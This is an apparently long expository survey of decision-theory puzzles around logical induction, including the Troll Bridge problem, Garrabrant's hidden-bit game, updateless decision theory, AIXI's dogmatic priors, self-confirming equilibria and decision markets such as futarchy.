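An agent can find out what it gains from being predicted only through trials that the predictor foresees. It also needs beliefs that leave an action open if its estimate for that action is to mean anything when it won't take it. Early exploration meets both conditions because someone chose the gap between the two stages by hand. A rule that found the right gap from experience, and still let the agent use what it learned late, would settle the question in favour of learning from trials. An agent following it would have to take the five in Garrabrant's game, and take both boxes only when X is true, without anyone supplying k, f or Y.

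*An environment for studying counterfactuals* turns this into a test without logical inductors. The agent receives accurate beliefs about its own behaviour and an observation that can reveal whether today is a trial. It must state what each action would lead to, and usually takes the best one. Stiennon scores it on its payoff and on how accurate its statement was for the action it took. An agent that ignores the observation has well-defined estimates but wastes information, while one that updates on it can give some actions zero probability.

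One commenter called exploration a hack even here, and wanted a theory that relies on an agent's ordinary uncertainty about what it will do before it has finished thinking. Stiennon agreed that exploration is a hack but was happy to rely on it for now, because he thinks the source of the uncertainty is a separate question. He later proposed an agent for this environment to replace the flawed construction. He had not yet built it with a logical inductor, and he wasn't sure how it would perform in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

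## Can respecting logic, or learning more, make decisions worse?

A better forecast can't hurt someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because the weather doesn't depend on what they know and they can always act as if they hadn't heard the forecast. This argument fails when the payoff depends on how the agent reasons, or on what it would have done with other information. An agent loses a large reward in the Troll Bridge problem because it accepts whatever it can prove, and in a game Garrabrant devised because it knows the value of a single bit.

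### A bridge that is safe to cross

Eisenstat found the result, and Demski tells it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can wade through a stream, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll under the bridge blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the version for agents that act on proofs, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing because the agent's logic is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction. Nearly everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent could cross and collect 10. The agent's program does the following.

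1. If there is a proof that crossing yields 10, it crosses.
2. Otherwise, if there is a proof that wading yields 10, it wades.
3. Otherwise, if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, it crosses.
4. Otherwise, it wades.

The agent asks about the highest payoff first. Like the chicken rule, this protects it from the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but the agent still refuses to cross. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

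1. Suppose that arithmetic proves T, and that the agent crosses.
2. By its program, the agent crosses only if there is a proof that crossing yields 10 or a proof that crossing yields 0.
3. The agent can't get two different amounts, so either proof, together with T, proves that it doesn't cross.
4. "If the agent crosses, it gets 10" is then provable as well, because its condition is provably false. That proof makes the agent cross, and arithmetic can prove that it does by following the search.
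5. Arithmetic therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. It is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if T is provable, T is true. Arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves T.

The agent finds the proof of T and wades. Demski's post leaves out step 4, which commenters supplied. Another commenter noticed that the post applies Löb's theorem inside the supposition that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The proof above fixes this by putting the supposition inside T, which already begins with "if the agent crosses".

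Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by stepping onto the bridge. Demski doesn't object to the refusal to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs can't show that the bridge is safe, since Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

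Eisenstat's version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll and has payoffs of 10, 0 or 5. He used it against the idea that when proofs about an untaken action conflict, the shorter one shows what would really have happened. Suppose the agent only searches proofs of up to n characters. The length of the proof that crossing is bad grows like the logarithm of n, so doubling n adds only a roughly fixed number of characters. Any proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise find it and cross, so the shorter proof is always the one about the explosion. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an improved measure of length, but according to a later note there, Eisenstat refuted that too.

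Eisenstat locates the mistake in step 2, which reasons from the action back to its cause by inferring from the agent's crossing that its search must have succeeded. That inference is sound when you are watching an agent. But to work out what an action would bring about, you should hold its causes fixed and follow only its effects. Causal models do this by cutting the links between an event and its causes, and Eisenstat wrote that logic had no good equivalent yet.

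### However small the loss

Demski's second version uses an agent that can weigh risks. A proof-based agent can't, so its refusal may seem excusable. The second agent gives probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable, and it chooses as follows.

1. If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses. (This is the chicken rule.)
2. If its probability of not crossing is zero, it doesn't cross.
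3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and wades if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line. Suppose again that T is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of T, so its conditional expectation is −10 for crossing and 0 for wading. Since crossing looked worse, the agent must have crossed because of the first line, and the troll blew up the bridge. So if T is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem T is again provable. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and wades.

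The argument works for a loss of any size, because it only requires that being blown up is worse than wading. By contrast, the size of the loss would matter to someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an explosion.

| Payoff if the bridge blows up | What that person expects from crossing | What the agent expects from crossing |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −0.10 | −1,000 |
| −10 | 9.80 | −10 |
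| −1 | 9.89 | −1 |
| −0.000001 | 9.90 | −0.000001 |

The person refuses only the first gamble, but the agent refuses all four, even the one where refusing means giving up 10 to avoid losing a millionth. It does this no matter how unlikely it thinks an inconsistency in arithmetic is.

A commenter objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's program, such as what it does by default. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. Even an agent that crosses when the two expectations are equal will still refuse to cross if the troll also blows up the bridge after a tie.

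Another commenter pointed out that a limited agent might cross because it hadn't found the proof, and that Löb's theorem doesn't directly cover a search that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski answered that the agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. He referred to Critch's bounded version of the theorem, and added that the argument then needs further assumptions, because a limited search might miss the right proof.

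### An agent that crosses for years and then stops

Forced exploration, which makes the agent cross at random now and then, does not show it that the bridge holds. Demski has the troll count a random trial as another dumb reason to cross and blow up the bridge on those occasions, even though crossing is safe at all other times.

Suppose there is a proof that crossing today yields −10. An agent that accepts the proof will cross today only in a trial or because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So if such a proof exists, crossing today yields −10, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

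An agent that uses a logical inductor may take a long time to find this argument. Demski describes one that learns to cross, reliably gets 10, and then finds the proof and stops. Suppose it explores on 2 per cent of days, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to cross. While it crosses on ordinary days, it averages 0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.7 a day. After it stops, it averages −0.1.

Nothing the agent sees afterwards corrects the belief. It now crosses only in trials, and every trial ends in an explosion, so its expectation of −10 for crossing is accurate. A trader that bets on crossing because it went well in earlier years loses money on each trial, and on the other days its bets are cancelled.

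Demski sketched the proof in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* but said he hadn't checked it in detail. The sketch also covers agents that use an early stage of the inductor to choose a policy. Using an earlier stage only delays the refusal, because as long as that stage keeps advancing, it will find the proof too. A commenter doubted the sketch and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the money wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to a dollar as soon as a sentence is proved, the proof would immediately bankrupt this trader. He expected much the same for an ordinary inductor, whose prices approach a dollar quickly but don't jump there, though he could see how the difference might block the argument.

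### Tighter beliefs and a worse choice

An inductor loses money when its prices lag behind the proofs. If a sentence has just been proved, and a contract that pays a dollar if it is true still costs 99 cents, anyone can buy the contract and gain a cent without risk. The criterion allows a bounded loss of this kind, but the inductor gets nothing in return for it, so by the standard of the betting test an agent improves its beliefs by raising the price to a dollar.

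Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that this improvement can ruin the agent's choices. An agent that respects logic loosely may cross the bridge, and tightening its beliefs would make it refuse. Every principle about beliefs favours tightening them. He finds it unprincipled to make an exception for trolls while wanting beliefs to be less exploitable everywhere else. Another fix, proposed by a commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), a retelling of the problem, is for the agent to treat a proof about its own action as only 99.9 per cent reliable, because the agent might malfunction. The post's author agreed that this can block the argument but called such adjustments ad hoc.

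Eisenstat's remedy for the two bills is to price everything proved at exactly a dollar. This is the same tightening that lets the Löbian proof determine what the agent does at the bridge, so the conflict is sharper.

### Limiting the size of bets

In 2018, a contributor to the forum where Demski posted his sketch showed how an inductor might be loosened enough for the agent to cross. In the 2016 algorithm, a trader's budget limits only how much it can lose. Once the deductive process has shown that crossing leads to an explosion, shares in "the agent crosses and gets across" are worthless in every plausible world. A trader with one dollar can then sell a billion of them at no risk. Its trades outweigh those of any richer trader that favors crossing, so the agent doesn't cross, which is why a proof of T would make T true.

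The modified algorithm also limits how many shares a trader can trade each day, based on how much money it would have left in its worst plausible world. The trader with one dollar can now sell about one share, and a trader with $10,000 can keep the price up even if there is a proof. "If T is provable, the agent won't cross" is then no longer true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof never appears.

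In this version, the agent gets 1 for crossing safely, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying put. The rich trader buys contracts on crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. With the trial rates used above, a contract bought at 51 cents gains 49 cents on 98 per cent of days and loses 51 cents on 1 per cent, an average gain of about 47.5 cents. The trader therefore gets richer by keeping the agent crossing the bridge.

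The loosened market is not strictly a logical inductor, because its prices catch up with proofs slowly enough that an efficient trader whose bets grow very fast could exploit it. According to its designer, every theorem in the 2016 paper still holds, because the traders in those proofs make modest bets. The argument that the agent keeps crossing relies on a conjecture about gamblers with unequal fortunes, and it assumes that news of safe crossings doesn't arrive systematically later than news of explosions. The designer also has to give a fortune to a trader who wants to cross. The designer calls the result a hack and expects a real solution to work without exploration.

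Unlimited bets are also a problem for Garrabrant's example with the two bills. If the deductive process reveals, before the agent chooses, that the ten yields 1, the 2016 budget rule lets any trader bet on this without limit, and the rich trader can't hold the price of the ten down. The 2018 post therefore rejects the example as it stands, though its author suspects that a suitable order of proofs could still lead an inductor to choose either bill. The rich trader's method does work when bets are capped, so the looseness that lets an agent cross the bridge can also keep it choosing the five. The method should also work under the 2016 rule if nobody can prove the payoff before the agent chooses.

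### Is the refusal sane?

Some commenters think the agent reasons well. One argues that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved that its own logic is consistent. That makes its logic inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski agrees that this is a fair account of the proof and that it isn't obviously crazy. But he compares the agent to a chess player who sees that exposing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, then rejects the move because only poor players expose their queens and a poor player would bungle the checkmate. The player should judge the move by what follows from it, and shouldn't lower their opinion of their own skill because they are considering it.

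The commenter replied that such caution can be sensible. If your skill varies from day to day and your last few moves were foolish, you shouldn't attempt a plan that needs careful play. Demski conceded this, but he still rejects the reasoning when it is circular, with the move looking foolish only because you would play badly after it, and bad play being expected only because the move is foolish. He could imagine accepting that the agent that acts only on proofs refuses to cross. But he thinks the agent with probabilities is simply wrong to refuse, because it had no earlier reason to think that crossing was foolish and could have crossed as a calculated risk.

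Another commenter offered a way to reconcile the two views. If you know the agent's program and see it step onto the bridge, you should conclude that its logic is broken and expect an explosion. The agent's expectations are right for an observer but wrong for the agent while it is deciding, because it should then consider only what its action causes. Demski agreed, and this is close to Eisenstat's diagnosis.

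Another proposal is for the agent to stop thinking when it sees that a line of thought is dangerous, or to erase the thought afterwards. Demski objects that the Löbian proof is short and that a bounded agent's early beliefs are poor, so an agent that stops early enough to miss the proof also stops before its beliefs are any good. He doubts that erasing works either. Suppose a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if you realise this. If you realise it and then erase the thought, you no longer know which action to take, and the predictor punishes you anyway.

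Demski also allows that the problem may be too hard to count against a theory that fails it. He is more inclined to accept this than to call the agent's expectations reasonable. He doesn't expect real agents to meet many trolls, and uses the problem to see how a theory of counterfactuals behaves in a case simple enough to analyse.

### The step that separate counterfactuals block

Demski and Eisenstat favour a hybrid theory in which the agent doesn't compute its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones. This theory blocks the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross, unless for a dumb reason".

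The argument fails if the agent acts on a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing. If T were provable, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then cross for an ordinary reason and get 10, because the troll would leave the bridge alone, and T would be false. So the agent can no longer prove "if T is provable, then T", and Löb's theorem doesn't give a proof of T. Without that proof, the conditional expectation can stay at 10 too, so the two expectations differ only in the hypothetical case where T is provable.

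A commenter objected that within the supposition the agent ignores conclusive evidence, since it crosses even though it has proved that crossing yields −10. An agent willing to do that might make bad choices elsewhere. Demski accepts that the agent ignores its proof, because any agent whose expectations follow everything it can prove will fail the problem. This agent's expectations depart from what it can prove only in a supposition that never comes true. The agent can learn to trust its counterfactual expectations by crossing bridges like this one and seeing what happens.

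The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide from conditional expectations, and that agents that do would refuse to cross. No agent could get across, so refusing would be correct and there would be no puzzle.

### A learner that doesn't use logic

A reinforcement learner that never looks for proofs can also fail to cross, depending on its initial estimate of what crossing is worth. A learner that starts with an estimate of 4 crosses on an ordinary day, gets 10, and keeps crossing. A learner that starts with an estimate of −1 crosses only in trials. The troll blows up the bridge every time, and the learner's estimate falls towards −10.

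Demski regards the second learner's failure as the milder problem, since a better starting estimate would have avoided it, while the agents that respect proofs refuse to cross whatever they believed at the start. A troll that also punishes anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings would make the learner's failure certain too. But nobody could then build up such a record, so the learner would be sensible to stay off the bridge.

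### A reward lost by knowing a bit

The failure to learn about untaken actions was one of the two obstacles that Garrabrant described in 2017. The other arises when an agent learns something that it would have done better not to act on. Each day, the agent again chooses between a five and a ten, but now there is also a random bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees the bit before it chooses. Its utility is

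U_n = (A_n + 100 × b_n × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

Q_n stands for the prices of a second, much stronger inductor that learns each bit only long afterwards. This inductor accurately predicts what the agent would do for either value of the bit, including in trials. Ignoring the division, the agent gets the number on its bill, plus a bonus of up to 100 when the bit is 1. The bonus is larger the more likely the agent would have been to take the five if the bit had been 0.

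| What the agent takes when the bit is 0 | What it takes when the bit is 1 | Payoff when the bit is 0 | Payoff when the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten | Five | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Five | Five | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Five | Ten | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so taking the five earns 5 less than taking the ten. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0. Its present choice doesn't affect that, so the ten is again worth 5 more. The agent takes the ten every day and averages 10. None of its beliefs is wrong, and no trader could profit by correcting them.

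If the agent couldn't see the bit, it would expect 55 from taking the five (5 plus half of 100) and 10 from taking the ten. The predictor foresees the agent's trials, so the agent could learn these payoffs from experience and would settle on the five. Seeing the bit therefore lowers its average payoff by 45 a day. The best policy uses the bit to average 57.5, which is 2.5 more than without it, but the agent gets this only if it sticks to the policy when the bit is 0.

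Trials can't teach it to take the five. Whenever the bit is 0, the five yields 5 and the ten yields 10, whether or not the choice is a trial, and the benefit of taking the five arrives on other days. Testing choices instead of beliefs doesn't help either. Suppose a BRIA followed the best policy. The hypothesis "when the bit is 1, take the ten and promise just under 110" always earns what it promises, so the agent's estimates must be about 110 on those days. To avoid overestimating overall, its estimates must average about 5 when the bit is 0. But then the agent would keep rejecting the hypothesis "take the ten, promise 10" on the days when the bit is 0, although that hypothesis also always earns what it promises, so the agent wouldn't be a BRIA.

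Garrabrant points out that before the agent sees the bit, it would want to commit to taking the five if the bit turned out to be 0. This is his reply to the defence that taking the five throws away 5 for nothing once the agent knows the bit is 0. In this game the agent would gain by paying anything up to 47.5 a day to be bound to the best policy. Such an agent would rather replace its own decision rule, which Garrabrant takes as a bad sign for the rule, and especially for our ability to understand what the agent will do.

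He also thinks the situation is common. If you want to be able to keep secrets, it can help to act evasively even when you have none, and accept the social consequences, so that nobody can learn anything from your evasiveness when you do. Poker players face the same problem, because a player whose bets depend only on their hand reveals it.

### Choosing a policy before looking

The usual remedy is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. The agent uses the probabilities it had before seeing the bit to choose a whole policy, which assigns an action to each thing it might see, and then follows that policy. In Garrabrant's game, it compares the four rows of the table at even odds, chooses the last, and takes the five whenever the bit is 0. In 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* described policy selection as one of two recent insights into decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision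 theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai recalls that the theory looked like a clear advance in its early days because it seemed to solve several problems at once. One of them is counterfactual mugging, which resembles Garrabrant's game. A predictor asks you for money after a coin lands one way, and would have given you much more if the coin had landed the other way, provided it predicted that you would pay.

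The remedy needs a set of earlier probabilities to return to. A Bayesian agent has one, because its current probabilities are its original ones conditioned on what it has seen, and it can always recalculate from the originals. Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor's beliefs don't have this structure. Its prices on day 1,000 depend on its traders' gains and losses since day 1, as well as on the theorems revealed in that time. The logical induction criterion also allows the early prices to be absurd.

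The difficulty is greatest when the bit is the result of a calculation, such as a late digit of π. If the agent goes back to the beliefs it had before it knew the digit, it also loses what it has since learned about everything else, including how the predictor works and what the bills are worth. It needs a state in which it doesn't know the result of that one calculation but keeps what it learned from all the others, and the inductor has no such state.

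*Universal Inductors* suggested a way around this. A universal inductor starts with no axioms and no deductive process to reveal theorems. You obtain beliefs about arithmetic by conditioning it on the axioms, so it seems to have something like a Bayesian prior. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why this doesn't work. The agent becomes uncertain about which logical theory it is in, but it needs to be uncertain about the results of computations. An inductor that has run for a long time may already have worked out what follows if arithmetic is the right theory, and removing the axioms doesn't undo that calculation.

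### Attempts since then

Demski's method of choosing a policy from an early stage of the inductor is the closest substitute. If the early stage can't yet work out the bit, it gives both values even odds and chooses the policy that averages 57.5. An agent using this method also pays in counterfactual mugging under the same condition. But someone still has to choose the stage by hand. Demski warned that an agent that uses too early a stage may hand over control to beings that we don't think exist. If the stage is too late, the agent misses chances to cooperate.

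He also explains why going back to an earlier stage helps. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare how they do. An agent inside the problem can't, because it sees only its actual situation. At an earlier stage, it doesn't yet know what it will do, so it can compare policies much as an outsider would. But each stage gives a different version of the problem, and Demski sees no reason to call any of them correct. The chosen policy also stays fixed, so the agent can't keep reconsidering which policy to use unless the policy includes doing so.

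By 2019 he had become more pessimistic. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* still treats updateless decision theory (UDT) as the ideal, and other theories as interesting mainly because nobody knows how to generalise UDT. But it argues that UDT doesn't provide the tools for coordination between several agents that he and others had once hoped for, and connects this with its difficulties over logical uncertainty. He acknowledges that his later proposals about counterfactuals don't solve the hidden-bit problem either.

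*UDT1.01* is an attempt, in a series of posts, to adapt updateless choice to agents with limited computing power, and it includes an explicit algorithm. The agent evaluates actions as it goes instead of planning for everything at the start. It values an action by adding up several kinds of effect, each judged by the beliefs of a suitable earlier version of itself. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* describes these effects, which include ordinary causal effects and the effects of acting now on other branches, meaning other ways things might have gone. In Garrabrant's game, taking the five when the bit is 0 has a causal effect of losing 5 and an effect on the other branch of gaining 100. The algorithm also has a term for cases where the earlier agent expected its later self to blunder by overlooking the special power of early commitments. If effects on other branches are rare and the agent limits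 how much it will do for their sake, ordinary causal effects will probably decide what it does.

Other work starts from Garrabrant's worry that an agent would want to replace its own decision rule. A property "tiles" if agents that have it keep it over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle to tiling results for agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. Stuart Armstrong had noted that agents that maximise expected utility avoid this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers such agents and sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

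## Does the same gap appear outside logical induction?

Even if no efficient trader can exploit an agent's beliefs, those beliefs can still lead it to take the five instead of the ten. If trading or the difficulty of reasoning about unproved sentences caused this gap, a different standard for beliefs might close it. But if the cause is that an agent's own actions determine which of its beliefs it tests, the gap should also appear among people playing games, in ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, and in real markets that make decisions.

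### Players who are right about everything they see

In a Nash equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about what the others would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. *Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) weakens this requirement, so that beliefs must be correct only about situations that actually arise. People who play the same game many times see what the others do, but not what the others would have done after a different move. A wrong belief about how others would respond to a move that is never made can therefore persist for any number of rounds.

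Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, illustrate this with a simplified version of a model of taxation by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution of income, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Investing costs 1 and returns 2, and luck brings the citizen another 2 half the time. Under high redistribution, the citizen gets 1 whatever happens, minus the cost of any investment. The government's payoff is the same as the citizen's, plus 0.5 for fairness if redistribution is high. The average payoffs are:

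| Policy | Citizen, if investing | Citizen, if not investing | Government, if citizen invests | Government, if citizen doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High redistribution | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Low redistribution | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under high redistribution the citizen doesn't invest, and the government gets 1.5. If the government believes that the citizen wouldn't invest under low redistribution either, it expects to get 1 from switching, so it never switches. In fact the citizen would invest, and the government would get 2. Each year the government sees no investment and gets 1.5, as it expected. Its false belief keeps it from trying low redistribution, just as the low price of the ten keeps the agent from taking the ten.

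This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, though a strange one. The citizen might plan never to invest under any policy, and loses nothing by this plan because low redistribution never happens. Nash and self-confirming equilibria differ more clearly when players also have to learn about events that nobody controls. The two bills are an example, with one player who has never seen the payoff from taking the ten. The agent must have the right belief about the ten in a Nash equilibrium, so it takes the ten, but in a self-confirming equilibrium it can take the five forever.

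A government that knows the citizen's payoffs can correct its belief by reasoning, since a citizen who can get 2 by investing won't settle for 1. Eisenstat's remedy for the two bills works in much the same way, but uses a proof about the ten instead of knowledge about the citizen. Neither method helps an agent that can't deduce what the untried action would bring.

Such an agent has to experiment. Fudenberg and Levine report that players who are patient enough, and whose initial beliefs are not too rigid, will experiment enough to learn what follows a single departure from their usual play. But false beliefs about what follows two or more departures can survive no matter how patient the players are, because those situations arise so rarely that there is little to gain from experimenting in them.

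Experiments of the wrong kind can also support a false belief. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that both grant monopolies to a foreign investor, who puts one unit of investment in each. Each unit yields a total of 3 to the country and the investor under monopoly, and would yield 4 under competition. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other. The refusing country gets nothing, so competition appears to drive investment away. If both countries refused, the investor would stay in both and each unit would yield 4, but trying competition in one country at a time cannot reveal this.

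Fudenberg and Levine also argue that people lose a lot this way in the laboratory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Responders who reject an offer know what they are giving up, but proposers don't know which other offers would have been accepted. Fudenberg and Levine calculate that the proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing losses.

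Subjects usually play only about ten rounds, which is too few to learn how often people reject each offer. But firms make small price changes all the time, so Fudenberg and Levine doubt that a false belief about demand could keep a price fixed for long. If payoffs change smoothly from one option to the next, an agent can learn which way to move by trying options close to its current one. It can't do this when choosing between the two bills, because there is no option in between.

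### An ideal reasoner that expects disaster

The gap also appears in AIXI, an uncomputable Bayesian agent that involves no traders and has no computational limits. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that AIXI can stick to almost any computable policy if its prior makes it expect hell for deviating. They call such a prior dogmatic.

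To build one, they start with any set of initial weights and add a hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves as the original weights predict as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The new hypothesis gets 1/ε times as much weight as all the original ones together. For ε = 0.1, the two losses are as follows.

1. The policy is to take the five, which pays 0.5. The new hypothesis and the original ones make the same predictions about everything the agent sees while it follows this policy.
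2. Bayes' theorem therefore never changes their relative weights. The new hypothesis keeps a probability of 10/11, and the others keep 1/11 between them.
3. Taking the five every day is worth 0.5 a day.
4. Taking the ten is worth 0 under the new hypothesis and at most 1 under the others, so at most 1/11, or about 0.09.
5. The agent takes the five every day.

The construction works as long as the agent expects more than ε from following the policy. If it expects less, it has little to lose by departing from the policy.

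In the two-bill problem, the hypothesis of disaster closely resembles the rich trader. Traders who are wrong about the ten need more than half of the money to keep the agent on the five. Likewise, the hypothesis needs more than half of the probability if the original beliefs are right that the ten pays 1. The trader keeps its money because bets on the ten lapse when the agent takes the five. The hypothesis keeps its probability because its predictions have all been as accurate as those of its rivals.

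Because AIXI cares about later days, the hypothesis has to predict that deviating would make all of them bad, just as a rich trader must make every later day look bad to stop an agent that explores for information. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it can't learn anything more from its observations. Suppose the agent gets 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half of them right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction to other Bayesian agents that consider the same environments. It gives each environment a twin that is identical until the agent deviates from the policy and disastrous afterwards, and puts much more weight on the twin.

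AIXI's weights depend on the choice of programming language, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which languages are natural. This makes it hard to blame the strange weights, although Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural. One suggestion is to require that the language can imitate a standard one with a short translation program. But with ε at 0.1, the language behind the dogmatic prior needs only about four extra bits to do this. For the standard language to imitate it in turn takes about as many bits as describing the policy, ε and the standard language, which is few if the policy is simple. The rule also doesn't settle which language should be the standard. An inductor's traders lack a natural order for much the same reason, so it is also hard to blame the trader's fortune.

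A Bayesian agent does become optimal without added exploration in ergodic Markov decision processes, where, roughly, the agent can always get back to any situation, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes. These conditions exclude traps and impatience, as Demski wanted to do for agents that use logical inductors. The result is encouraging for his conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the result concerns agents that do exact Bayesian updating.

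Outside that class, the agent needs to explore more than is optimal under its own beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling as one way to do this. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, another Bayesian agent with extra exploration, falls short of the best possible value, but its average shortfall over time tends to zero whatever universal weights it starts with. Leike and Hutter point out that it achieves this by taking actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. No agent can make the shortfall itself, rather than its average, tend to zero in every computable environment.

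### Markets that make the choice

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. In these markets, an organisation opens a market on the outcome of each option, chooses the option with the best forecast, and cancels the bets on the others. The simple agent built on a logical inductor chooses in the same way, but the traders in Hanson's markets are people, who may have reasons to lie.

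Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company uses a quadratic rule to pay each expert for improving on the previous forecast. An expert who believes the chance is q, when the previous forecast was r, expects to earn 2(q − r)² by reporting q.

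If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and cancels the market on solar. The expert earns nothing because the honest report doesn't change the forecast for wind. If the expert reports the truth about solar but claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar. The expert then earns 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 on average, and loses nothing on the false claim about wind because the company cancels that market. The company has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

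Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already shown in 2010 that if the forecasts fully determine the company's choice, no payment rule can make honesty the single best report for every expert. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty in this strict sense only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. Suppose the company will certainly choose solar. Two experts who disagree only about wind then expect the same payment as each other for any given report, so the payment can't make both of them strictly prefer to report honestly.

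They also show that this condition is enough, provided the company divides each payment by the probability of the option it took. Options with a low probability then pay out rarely but in larger amounts, and the expected payment is the same as if every market had settled. Exp4 corrects its reward estimates by the same division. Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent of the time:

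| The expert's report | Average payment if the company always takes the favourite | Average payment if it takes the other 5% of the time and adjusts payments |
|---|---|---|
| Solar 1/3, wind 2/5 (honest) | 0 | 0.22 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0 (false) | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Honesty now pays, but the company has to invest in solar 5 per cent of the time even when it knows that wind is better. It can make this share as small as it likes, but the payments grow in inverse proportion. An option with a probability of one in a million would need payments a million times the usual size.

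A logical inductor doesn't adjust its contracts in this way, so a tiny chance of a trial is not enough to correct its prices. The trials have to continue until they ruin the rich trader. Chen and colleagues assume that the experts already have beliefs and ask whether the experts will report them, while Garrabrant's example concerns which beliefs survive. In his market, the traders who are right about the ten are honest but still have no effect. In both cases, bets on an option that nobody takes are cancelled, so being wrong about it loses no money.

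*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the random rule to markets in which people trade shares instead of announcing forecasts. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses simulated markets with such payments to train a group of agents on a bandit problem in which each agent has different information.

The company can avoid random choices by asking a single expert to recommend an option rather than forecast them all. If it wants the highest expected profit, it could pay the expert a fixed share of its profit, and the expert would then recommend the option they believe is best. Chen and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist for a broad class of preferences. With this approach, the company learns nothing about the other options and relies on the expert's beliefs being good. The auction behind a BRIA also pays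 the hypothesis that made the winning recommendation. But the hypotheses start with no record, so the BRIA has to test them.

### Do the prices show what a choice would cause?

Hanson's proposal to run governments by decision markets is called futarchy. In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prices give the wrong information even if everyone is honest. People with high vitamin D are less likely to die, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. You should therefore pay much less for a bet that a random person will die if the bet applies only when that person has high vitamin D, even if you think the vitamin does nothing. Dynomight later found that others had made essentially the same point, including Demski in 2017 and Anders_H in 2015, whose *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a society that chooses wrongly because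 it follows such prices.

Hanson accepts that the problem exists, but he replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that it is small and that markets can avoid it. In *Decision Selection Bias* he gives the example of a company deciding whether to keep its chief executive. Suppose its shares will be worth 80 or 120 with equal probability if it keeps her, and 105 if it doesn't. If the board finds out which is true before it decides, it keeps her only when the shares would be worth 120. Traders who know this will price the shares at 120 on the condition that she stays, although the expected value of the shares if the company keeps her is only 100, given what the traders know.

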